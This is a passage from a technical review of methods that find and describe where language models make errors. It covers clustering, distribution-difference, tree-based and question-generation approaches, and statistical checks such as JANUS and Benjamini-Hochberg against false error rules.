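A model may do much better on the questions that fit a description than on those in the region itself, even if the description passes DISCERN's test. A region is usually a small part of the data, so a description that fits 80% of the questions inside it and 20% of those outside can fit many more questions outside than inside.

A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A search finds a region of 50 questions, of which the model got 30 wrong. A written description of the region fits 80% of the questions inside it and 20% of those outside. Both inside and outside the region, the model errs at the same rate on questions that fit the description as on those that don't.

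| Questions | Number | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the region | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| In the region and fitting the description | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Outside the region but fitting the description | 190 | 34 | 156 | 18% |
| All that fit the description | 230 | 58 | 172 | 25% |

The region's error ratio is 1.5, which would easily justify a warning, but the description's ratio is 58/172, or 0.34. Someone who followed the description as a rule would avoid 58 wrong answers and give up 172 right ones. Coverage still rises, from 15% for the region to 29% for the description.

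*SEAL* provides real examples, because its developers measured the classifier's accuracy on all the reviews that matched a label. GPT-3 wrote the label "Club reviews" from a cluster of fewer than 25 reviews, all among those with the highest loss. The label matched 574 reviews, and the classifier got 90% of them right, compared with 95% overall. The paper reports 16 labels, after leaving out generic ones. Only "SD card reviews" had an error ratio above 0.5, and it matched 13 reviews.

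A sentence that is wider than its region can still be correct. The boundaries that search algorithms draw are unreliable, and the model may also do badly on questions outside the region that fit the sentence. The sentence then describes the weakness better than the region does. IntegrAI-Describe and DISCERN treat any outside example that fits the description as a counterexample, even if the tested model got it wrong. They could therefore replace a sound description with a narrower one that follows an arbitrary boundary.

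Conversely, the search may find a region that no short sentence accurately describes. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this to finding regions and describing them in separate steps, and suggest that future methods do both together.

### Describing errors without knowing their cause

Konforti and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the model writing the description has no access to how the tested model reached its answers. Its explanation of the errors is therefore only a guess, which its own biases may affect. For one group of misclassified portraits of women, Domino's keywords gave "man" as the cause of the errors.

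Their alternative, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a picture of a skin lesion, and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts alone. Researchers can change a concept, for instance from present to absent, and see how the diagnosis changes. CB-SLICE uses such changes to find the concepts that most influence the wrong predictions, and groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it, and records whether the model predicted each concept correctly. In a test on adding two handwritten digits, one group contained sums in which the model had mistaken a 3 on the right for a 2, and so answered 5 instead of 6.

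Knowing the cause of errors can also show that a description is too broad. In a standard collection of bird photographs, most landbirds appear against land, and one group of errors is usually described as "landbirds on water". But the concept model classified about 80% of the photographs of landbirds on water correctly. In one group that it got wrong, it had also misjudged whether the bird was medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the collection are waterbirds. A warning about all landbirds on water would cover many pictures that the model classifies correctly. This is the main reason for a user to care about the cause, since a description that reliably predicts errors would be just as useful to her without it.

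CB-SLICE can't be used on chat assistants because they lack the layer of labelled concepts it relies on. Konforti and colleagues tested it only on images, and it needs a specially trained model and a full set of concept labels, which for the bird photographs alone covered 112 features of the birds. The nearest substitute in a language model is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. When Stringham and colleagues gave IntegrAI this reasoning along with the questions, its descriptions matched the known failure patterns better in three of seven test settings, worse in three, and equally well in one.

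## Methods that start from descriptions instead of clusters

Domino, IntegrAI-Discover and Mapper graphs all find a region first and then describe it, and the description often fits many questions outside the region. The alternative is to start with a description, collect the questions that fit it, and count the model's errors among them. The error ratio then applies to the description the user will read, although a language model still has to judge which questions fit, and the user may judge differently.

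### Asking a model what the errors have in common

The simplest method uses a single prompt. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had answered wrongly and asked for the most salient hypotheses about where that model is likely to fail. They told GPT-4o that the hypotheses were for teaching other users, gave examples such as "requires addition with two-digit numbers" and "contains negation words in the question", and warned against vague words like "complex". They also told it to answer "None" if the errors had nothing distinctive in common.

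GPT-4o had to find features that distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones, but its prompt included only the wrong ones. It therefore could not tell whether a subject appeared often among the errors because the tested model was weak at it or because many of the questions covered it. Clustering only the errors has the same drawback. GPT-4o also had to write descriptions that fit as many of the errors as possible, which favours broad ones. Even so, this method matched known failure patterns better than IntegrAI did in five of seven test settings.

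### Comparing the wrong answers with the right ones

TextDiff and D5, which were not originally designed to find errors, supply the missing comparison. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method, which later papers call TextDiff, for answering questions such as how opinions on Twitter had changed in a year. The method takes two collections of texts and looks for a statement that is true more often in one than in the other. GPT-3 reads samples from both and proposes candidate statements.

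Two collections can differ in many ways that don't matter to the user, so Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state a goal. They found that language models then propose more relevant differences. In their example, someone comparing patients' reports might learn that patients taking a certain drug more often "mention feelings of paranoia". They collected 675 open-ended problems of this kind from business, health, the humanities and other fields. Some of the results were new to them, including error patterns in language-processing models.

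To adapt D5 to error rules, Stringham and colleagues used the questions a model got wrong as one collection and those it got right as the other. GPT-4o read both and proposed descriptions. It then took a sample from each collection and judged whether each description applied to each question. The method used these judgements to score the descriptions.

A simple score for a description is a − b, where a is the share of the wrong answers that fit it (its coverage) and b is the share of the right answers that fit it. The table applies this score to the invented model from the first section, which got 200 questions wrong and 800 right.

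| Description | a | b | a − b | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations about pirate ships | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.4 points | 3.0 |
| Linear equations in one variable | 20% | 6.25% | 13.75 points | 0.8 |
| Complex problem solving | 80% | 67.5% | 12.5 points | 0.30 |
| Any question at all | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |

Under a − b, a description that fits everything scores zero. The score used with Mapper graphs, coverage times error ratio, ranked such a description above linear equations. Subtraction does not solve the whole problem, because "complex problem solving" still ranks near the top. Dividing a by b would rank the descriptions in the same order as the error ratio, with the pirate ships first.

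Zhong and colleagues warn that D5 finds correlations, not causes. A correlation is enough for a user only if it also holds for the questions she asks. If a benchmark's hardest problems happen to mention money, "involves money" may describe a model's errors on that benchmark well but not help predict its errors on other questions.

### A fixed list of capabilities

QualEval (Murahari and colleagues, 2024) makes its list of descriptions without looking at the errors. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented it because the original code was not yet available. This version splits the benchmark into batches of 20 questions, and GPT-4o mini lists the capabilities that each batch requires. It then merges the lists, up to 80 capabilities at a time, until 20 capabilities remain. GPT-4o mini scores the relevance of every capability to every question from 1 to 5. An optimisation step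 then assigns each question to exactly two capabilities to maximise total relevance, while keeping the number of questions per capability roughly proportional to that capability's scores. The capabilities with the lowest accuracy are the evaluated model's weaknesses.

Counting comes last here, so a subject no longer looks weak just because it is common. The drawback is that 20 descriptions have to cover the whole benchmark, whatever the model's weaknesses are. Zeng and colleagues ran QualEval on the results of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. One of the ten weaknesses it returned was "Employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies". The model got 48.9% of the test questions that fit this description right, compared with 48.7% on the whole test set.

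### How EvalTree builds its tree

EvalTree avoids having to choose one level of detail in advance. It arranges the questions in a tree that runs from the whole benchmark down to single questions, and then looks for weaknesses at every level. Building the tree takes four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase naming the skill required, without the question's particulars. A problem about a truck driver's fuel and one about a cake recipe could both become "adding fractions with different denominators".
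2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each phrase.
3. K-means divides the questions into clusters according to these embeddings. It tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the best silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. It then divides each cluster in the same way, and stops when no division has a score above zero.
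4. GPT-4o mini summarises the phrases in the smallest clusters, then summarises those summaries to describe the clusters above them, and so on up to the top.

EvalTree still uses clustering, but it clusters descriptions of skills instead of the questions themselves. A question's topic, such as trucks or cakes, no longer affects how it is grouped.

The four steps do not use the model's answers, so the same tree works for any number of models. But this also means EvalTree can find only weaknesses that match a branch. If a model often fails on problems with very large numbers, whatever skill they require, those failures would be spread across the tree and might not make any single node look weak. Zeng and colleagues list model-dependent trees as future work.

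### Testing a node

Each node of the tree has a description and a set of questions, so the next step is to calculate the model's accuracy at each node. On MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions right at a node about calculating combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% at a node about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The error ratios are 0.33 and 1.04, so only the trigonometry node would reach the minimum of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues require.

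A small node can have a low accuracy by chance. EvalTree therefore asks whether the accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ, which the researcher chooses. Take an invented node, "calculating with fractions", with 40 questions, of which the model got 18 right, and a threshold of 60%. If the model's true accuracy on such questions were 60%, it would get 24 of the 40 right on average. The binomial distribution gives the chance that it would get 18 or fewer:

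$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{18} \binom{40}{i}\, 0.6^{\,i}\; 0.4^{\,40-i} \approx 0.039$$

This is below 0.05, the usual limit and the one EvalTree uses, so the node passes the test for weakness. With 19 right answers, p would be 0.074 and it would fail. The result depends on the number of questions as well as the accuracy. A node with 9 right answers out of 20 has the same 45% accuracy, but its p is 0.13, so it fails too. A node with five questions, the smallest size EvalTree considers, passes at this threshold only if the model got all five wrong.

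Passing is not enough for a node to count as a weakness. All its direct children with at least 20 questions must pass as well. Suppose the fractions node has two children:

| Node | Questions | Right | Accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with fractions | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.039 |
| Multiplying fractions | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.87 |
| Adding fractions with different denominators | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.0003 |

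The model multiplies fractions fairly well but has trouble adding them. A warning about all calculations with fractions would make the user give up 14 right answers on multiplication to avoid 6 wrong ones. EvalTree therefore skips the parent node and extracts the node on addition below it. It does not search below a node it has extracted, so the extracted nodes never overlap.

However, the rule on children can make EvalTree miss a weakness, because it treats a child with too little evidence the same as a child where the model does well. Suppose the 18 right answers were split evenly, with 9 in each child. Each child would have a p of 0.13 and fail the test, because 20 questions are too few to show that an accuracy of 45% is significantly below 60%. EvalTree would then reject both children, and reject the parent because its children failed. It would miss the weakness unless some smaller node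 further down passed.

The opposite risk is a false alarm. With a limit of 0.05, a node with a true accuracy of exactly 60% can pass up to 5% of the time. In a tree with 200 such nodes, up to ten would pass by luck on average, though the rule on children would remove some of them. Statisticians usually tighten the limit when they run many tests. Zeng and colleagues instead suggest allowing for the problem when choosing τ. This can work well. For example, if the model's true accuracy at a 40-question node were 75%, the chance of 18 or fewer right answers would be about one in 20,000. But the paper gives no formula for how far below the model's usual accuracy τ should be.

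The extracted nodes were checked on questions kept out of the search. Starting at the top of the tree, each new question was assigned at every level to the cluster whose centre was closest to the question's skill phrase. On MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks, accuracy on the questions that reached a weak node was generally below the threshold. Most of the nodes therefore reflect more than luck, although this result is only weak evidence about any single node.

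### EvalTree against TextDiff and QualEval

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with QualEval and with a version of TextDiff. In that version, GPT-4o read 50 questions the tested model had got wrong and 50 it had got right, and proposed 20 weaknesses. GPT-4o mini then identified which questions each weakness applied to, and the method kept the weaknesses whose questions the tested model answered least accurately.

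One comparison measured how badly the tested model did on new questions that fit the descriptions. It used MATH and WildChat10K, a set of 10,000 opening requests from people's real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat10K's requests have no answer key, so GPT-4o mini compared the responses of two small models and the researchers counted how often it preferred one of them. For lists of 1 to 20 weaknesses, performance was consistently lowest on the questions that fit EvalTree's descriptions. TextDiff had an unfair advantage because it chose its weaknesses with the same judge and prompt that the researchers used for scoring, but EvalTree still did better.

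The descriptions varied in quality. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, one EvalTree description covered polynomial equations and their complex roots, where the model got 16.7% of the matching test questions right. Another covered "numerical properties and representations across various numeral systems", where the model got 46.5% right, only slightly below its overall 48.7%. One TextDiff description covered matrices and determinants, where the model got 60% right.

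For the other comparison, the researchers invented a model and planted ten weaknesses in it. The model had a 70% chance of correctly answering a MATH question to which none of the weaknesses applied. In the version with the most severe weaknesses, each one that applied to a question multiplied that chance by 0.2, so one weakness reduced it to 14% and two to 2.8%. The table gives the results when each method returned ten weaknesses. Precision is the average share of questions fitting a returned description that also fit a planted weakness. Recall is the average share of questions fitting a planted weakness that also fit a returned description. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

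| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

QualEval's recall is nearly perfect because its descriptions are broad enough to cover almost every question. That breadth also lowers its precision, and about two thirds of the questions it flagged had nothing to do with the planted weaknesses. EvalTree missed more, but its precision was about twice as high. One planted weakness was solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which connect a polynomial's coefficients with the sums and products of its roots. EvalTree's description mentioned Vieta's formulas, while TextDiff's mentioned only polynomials and their roots.

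This test probably favors EvalTree. The researchers wrote all ten weaknesses as skills, which is also how EvalTree labels questions, and GPT-4o mini both wrote the labels and judged which questions fit each weakness. None of the ten was a weakness such as negation words in the question, which the examples in the direct prompt would encourage a model to suggest. The comparison shows that EvalTree is good at finding weak skills, but not that the weaknesses of real models are usually skills.

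EvalTree is also much cheaper. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff and about 8 times as much with QualEval. TextDiff checks every question against every candidate, so 4,000 questions and 20 candidates require 80,000 calls to a language model. EvalTree needs one call to label each question and one to describe each node, or fewer than 8,000 in all. Its cost doesn't increase with the number of weaknesses requested.

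### Recognising a skill before asking

A user could apply only some of these results to a question she has not yet asked. The node about trigonometry in GPT-4o mini's results would help her if she can recognise a trigonometry problem. Vieta's formulas are harder to recognise. A problem may ask for the sum of the squares of a polynomial's roots without mentioning the formulas, and only someone who already knows how to solve it would see that it calls for them.

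The difficulty comes from how EvalTree makes its labels. GPT-4o mini sees the correct solution both when it writes each label and when it judges whether a question fits a description. The accuracies in the comparison therefore apply to a reader who knows how the problem is solved. Users without that knowledge are the most likely to want the model's help, and they will sort some questions differently.

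Another problem with summarising from the bottom up is that descriptions become vague towards the top of the tree, because a parent's description has to cover everything its children cover. One of the weaknesses EvalTree found in Llama 3.1 8B was about geometric properties, relationships and transformations "across various contexts and configurations". This adds nothing to "geometry", which would be quite a usable rule by itself, as the model got only 37.7% of the matching questions right. Finally rewriting the extracted descriptions for users and recounting the errors could help with both problems.

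### ErrorMap: describing the mistake

Two systems from early 2026 also start from descriptions, but they describe what went wrong in an answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used one of them, ErrorMap, to make the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas. ErrorMap works in two stages. In the first, a language model examines one wrong answer at a time, along with the question and, where available, the reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists the steps or facts that a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each, and gives a short label to only the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from it.

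In the second stage, a language model receives the labels in batches, along with how often each occurs. It drafts a set of categories from the first batch, revises them as more batches arrive, and checks the final list for ambiguity. It then assigns every error to a category. The same procedure can divide a category further.

ErrorAtlas uses about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, some 7,000 wrong answers in all. Its categories covered 95.2% of them. As a check on the assignments, a second language model chose between an error's assigned category and a random one, and it picked the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because a guess would be right half the time and the random category is often obviously wrong. Stronger evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where ErrorMap sorted GPT-4o's mistakes in roughly the same proportions as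 people who had analysed them by hand.

The results also show that a benchmark's subject can be misleading about why models fail on it. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing parts of the answer. A rule against using a model for "questions that require reasoning" would give the wrong cause for nearly half of the errors.

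Most of the categories are useful only after the model has answered, for example as a list of things to check. "Missing Required Element", one of the most common, can remind a user to check that the answer covers everything the question asked for. The categories can also help someone choose between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro made significantly fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a user might pay for Pro for calculations and use Flash for other work.

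Combining the categories with subjects comes closer to warning users in advance, because a user knows the subject of her question before she asks it. On MMLU-Pro, factual errors made up an unexpectedly large share of the errors in health, even larger than in history. But since this is again a share of the errors, she cannot infer from it how often the model errs on health questions.

### ProbeLLM: writing new questions to find failures

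All the methods so far depend on questions that someone has already collected. ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, starts with benchmark questions and uses a language model with web search and a Python interpreter to write new ones, with reference answers the model can check. The tested model answers each question, and another language model compares its answer with the reference.

The search alternates between two ways of writing a question. In "macro" mode, the generator receives representative examples of the questions tried so far and writes one on a different topic. In "micro" mode, it makes a small change to an earlier question, such as replacing a name or a property, to test whether the failure recurs.

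Every question becomes a node in a search tree, and the program has to decide which one to develop next. If N(u) is the number of times it has developed node u and N(v) the number for its child v, it scores the child as

$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where p̂(v) is the share of new questions developed from v that the tested model got wrong. The second term rewards nodes that the program has rarely tried, and β sets the size of the reward. Suppose N(u) is 20 and β is 0.5. A child with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.87, while one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 1.11. The program chooses the less familiar child, although its failure rate so far is lower.

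Huang and colleagues ran this search on 12 models, with 100 rounds starting from each of five benchmarks. When the search started from MMLU, error rates ranged from 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. The search cost less than $0.10 per question, so 500 questions for one model cost less than $50.

To find patterns, ProbeLLM clusters the failures by their combined descriptions of question and mistake. A language model then describes each cluster. For larger clusters, ProbeLLM gives this model a few typical failures, plus some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question the tested model got right. IntegrAI-Describe uses outside examples for the same purpose, but must take them from a fixed dataset. ProbeLLM's small changes can produce a closer match, such as two questions that differ only in one name.

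Five annotators trained in computer science checked samples of the results. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with all the automatic verdicts on the models' answers. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they identified the one from the other cluster 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. However, between 32% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of a model's failures belonged to no cluster, so even perfect cluster descriptions would not explain them.

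In a comparison of several generations of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average error rate of 75% and 16 clusters of failures, while GPT-5.2 had 29% and 5 clusters. Users could easily apply some of the descriptions before asking a question. For example, one of GPT-5.2's clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of the spectra that chemists use to study unpaired electrons. Anyone with such a question would recognise it, but very few users will ever have one, as with the equations about pirate ships.

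ProbeLLM's error rates also cannot be the basis for a rule, because the program returns to places where the model has already failed. Its questions are therefore harder for that model than ordinary questions on the same subject. The clusters contain only failures, so before teaching one of these descriptions, someone would have to count the model's right and wrong answers on ordinary questions that fit it.

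## Checking whether a rule is true

A search for error rules can miss real weaknesses in the model and report false ones. Researchers can measure the misses by running the search on data where they already know some of the weaknesses. False rules are harder to catch, because a rule that matches none of the known weaknesses may still be true.

### Recovering known patterns

Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why teaching people a model's errors had helped so little on MMLU. One possible reason was that the errors had no pattern worth teaching. To check, they counted errors under the meta-labels of MMLU and MathCAMPS and kept every group with an error ratio of at least 0.5.

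| Model and questions | Groups kept | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 (every subject) | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku also had seven such groups each on MathCAMPS, and Claude 3 Opus had four. So there were patterns to teach, at least for these models.

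The table understates GPT-4o's weaknesses because it omits simultaneous equations, and the model got all of those problems wrong. With 100 problems per standard, they account for about a quarter of its roughly 390 errors, more than twice the share of the only group the table lists.

The next test was whether four methods could recover these patterns without seeing the labels. For each known pattern, OpenAI's o3-mini rated how closely every generated description matched it, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The pattern's score was the highest of these ratings, and a method's score was the average across patterns. Stringham and colleagues judged that a description scoring 4 is generally detailed enough to teach, while one scoring 3 can mislead.

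| Model and questions (known patterns) | Direct prompt | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
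| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

IntegrAI's best score was 3.25, for Opus, when it also received the model's written reasoning. Stringham and colleagues conclude that the direct prompt nearly recovers the known patterns, and that inaccurate descriptions from IntegrAI may explain why the earlier teaching failed.

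The first conclusion is too favorable. All the scores above 4 come from MMLU mathematics, where every subject passed the threshold, so a method could do well by listing the topics of the questions without identifying where the model fails. In health, where only two subjects passed, the score for Mapper graphs fell from 4.53 to 1.67. Without MMLU mathematics, the direct prompt still scores higher than IntegrAI, averaging 3.4 against 3.0, but its average is below the level that Stringham and colleagues consider good enough to teach.

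A score of about 3 is also easy to get. One description generated for Opus was "requires addition of fractions". The judge gave it a 3 against three of the four known patterns and a 2 against the other, so this phrase alone would have averaged 2.75. IntegrAI averaged 3.00 on the same task. One of its descriptions, about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", scored 3 as a match for abstract algebra, although it would also fit many other areas of mathematics.

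The score measures recall but not precision, so three false descriptions out of four would not lower a method's score. Stringham and colleagues limited how many extra descriptions D5 and IntegrAI could add by telling them how many patterns to return, but nobody searching for unknown weaknesses would know that number. They acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge everything a method produces.

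Poor descriptions can't be the only reason the teaching failed. Stringham and colleagues taught people the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used, and people got better at anticipating errors.

Image researchers have similar trouble with recall. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that a method may split one known group in two or merge two groups into one, so its recall depends on what counts as a match. Earlier work therefore mostly reported the share of the top-ranked images in a found group that belong to a known group. Domino's 64% is one such figure, and it measures whether the method collected the right images but not whether anyone could describe them correctly.

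### The worst of many groups

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failure cases from failure modes. A failure case is a wrong answer to one question, such as one about fractions, while a failure mode is a tendency to get such questions wrong. A rule about fractions is true only if the model has that tendency, which a handful of wrong answers can't establish.

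The luck that can make a node in EvalTree's tree look weak affects any search that examines many groups. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers wrong on every kind of question, so it has no weak spots. A researcher sorts 1,000 questions into 50 groups of 20 and picks out the worst. The average group has six wrong answers, but some have more by luck. The chance that a particular group has ten or more is 4.8%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does is

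$$1 - (1 - 0.048)^{50} \approx 0.91$$

The researcher will almost certainly find a group with an error ratio of 1 or more, which is at least twice the usual minimum. On new questions from that group, the model would still get 30% wrong, an error ratio of 0.43, so the rule would be false even though every wrong answer behind it was real.

This is called a selection effect, and it gets stronger as the search gets wider. IntegrAI-Discover can move and reshape its regions freely, so it has far more than 50 to choose from. A language model that reads a list of errors and proposes a pattern also chooses among many possible descriptions, and there is no record of how many.

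Madras and colleagues measured how often such unaided judgement is wrong. They had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as which recipes a model writes at greater length in French than in English, or when an image generator draws cats of a certain colour. Some methods asked the tested model to describe itself, while others involved a long investigation with notes. None used a statistical test. They then retested each pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

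Most of these patterns were habits rather than errors, so the rates may differ for error rules. But the direct prompt that did best in Stringham and colleagues' test also relies on a language model's impression of some examples.

### JANUS

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, present a procedure called JANUS for checking patterns that someone has already proposed. It starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is longer than the median. The researcher divides the questions at random into a discovery set and a holdout set, then follows four steps:

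1. For each property, calculate the gap on the discovery set. This is the error rate on questions with the property minus the error rate on those without it.
2. Create decoys. Each decoy is a copy of a real property with its yes and no labels shuffled among the questions. It has as many yeses as the original but no connection to the errors, so any gap it shows is due to luck.
3. Compare the real gaps with the decoys' gaps, and set a threshold that few decoys reach.
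4. Recalculate the gap on the holdout set for every property that passed. Report the property only if the gap has the same direction as before and is at least 10 percentage points.

For step 3, let L be the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. At a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties whose gap is at least that large in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys. The estimated share of false patterns among those that pass is

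$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%. In an invented example with 10 properties and 200 decoys, 7 properties and 24 decoys (12%) pass at a threshold of 20 points. If passing were only luck, 12% of the 10 properties, or 1.2, would pass. Dividing 1.2 by the 7 that did pass gives an estimate of 17%, which is too high. At 25 points, 6 properties and 10 decoys pass, so the estimate is 8% and those 6 properties go on to the holdout check.

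Repantis and colleagues first tried this on a task they had designed to contain a weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a contract's renewal code in a set of linked tables. In the easy version, one table gave the code for each project. In the hard version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. In one error, the model answered with the vendor's identifier, as if it had stopped after the first step. Overall, the model got 102 of the 160 questions right, and JANUS confirmed six patterns.

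| Property | Error with it | Error without it | Discovery gap | Holdout gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
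| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six rules describe the same weakness, which is long chains of lookups. A rule can also be confirmed when part of its description doesn't matter. The model got 57.5% of the long-chain questions wrong when the tables were written as running text, compared with 65% of all long-chain questions, so running text did not make long chains harder. The rule combining the two passed because JANUS compared those questions with all the others, most of which had short chains. A user who learned all five rules would have more to remember than "do not rely on the model for long chains of lookups", and some of the extra detail would be wrong.

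Repantis and colleagues then applied JANUS to two public benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model correctly answered 84 of 150 questions on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points on the discovery questions, but only one of them also exceeded 95% of the decoys. For that property, the model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions whose text was dense with named entities, such as people and places. The gap was only 5 points on the holdout questions, so the property failed.

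Without such a check, the results can look impressive. Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine, a program that searches through combinations of properties, and it found a group of LongBench v2 questions with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. One of the three properties defining the group was a low density of named entities, whose link to errors had nearly vanished on the holdout questions.

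### Standard tests do as well

A permutation test calculates the p-value, which is the proportion of random reassignments of the labels that give a gap at least as large as the real one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then allows for the number of properties tested. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position r with a limit of qr/L, where L is the number of properties and q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will tolerate. It accepts every property up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

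With ten properties and q = 0.10, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.08, and the rest are larger than 0.1, the first four properties pass. The fifth fails because 0.08 is above its limit of 0.05.

Repantis and colleagues found that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS on the table task and none on the two benchmarks. It also produced fewer false alarms when the researchers ran both methods on errors shuffled 50,000 times to remove any real pattern. With the LongBench v2 settings, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of the shuffles, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered the JANUS rate to about 4%. The decoys make it easy to understand how patterns can appear by luck, but these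 results give no reason to prefer them to the standard test.

The more important limit is power, the chance of confirming a pattern that really exists. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, the error rate was 40% on questions without the property and higher on questions with it. When the true gap was 5 to 15 points, JANUS confirmed the pattern less than 10% of the time. It reached about 80% only when the gap was 36 to 37 points with the settings for the table task or MuSiQue, and 46 to 47 points with the settings for LongBench v2. An audit this small could easily miss a weakness like GPT-3.5's on machine-learning questions in MMLU, where its error rate was 26 points above its overall rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 may therefore still have weak spots on MuSiQue and LongBench v2, despite the empty results there.

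More questions would help, especially for rare patterns. Repantis and colleagues give an approximation for the number of holdout questions needed. Let δ be the true gap, c the minimum gap required, p₀ the error rate without the property, and π the share of questions that have it. For an 80% chance of passing the holdout check, the number is about

$$\frac{0.71}{(\delta-c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

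Checking a pattern that fits half of all questions takes about 70 holdout questions, while checking one that fits one question in twenty takes about 360. These figures assume a 40% error rate on questions without the pattern, a true gap in error rates of 20 points and a required gap of 10. The full audit needs more questions because both patterns must also get through the discovery stage. Most rules worth teaching are probably closer to the rare case, since very broad warnings are of little use.

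### What retesting costs

Holding back questions for testing patterns leaves fewer for finding them. Madras and colleagues measured this effect by giving each method half its usual number of queries to find patterns and using the other half to test them. They used a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when the patterns are related, as with the five patterns about long chains. The share of false patterns fell to about the target of 10%, but the methods also found 36% fewer true ones on average.

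Part of this loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of patterns in advance. If a researcher allows for 90 patterns but tests only 30, each one has to meet a standard of evidence three times as strict as necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, adjusts the standard to the number actually tested. It found more true patterns than comparable methods while keeping the share of false ones within the target. When many people will follow a warning, it seems reasonable to miss some true patterns in order to avoid most of the false ones.

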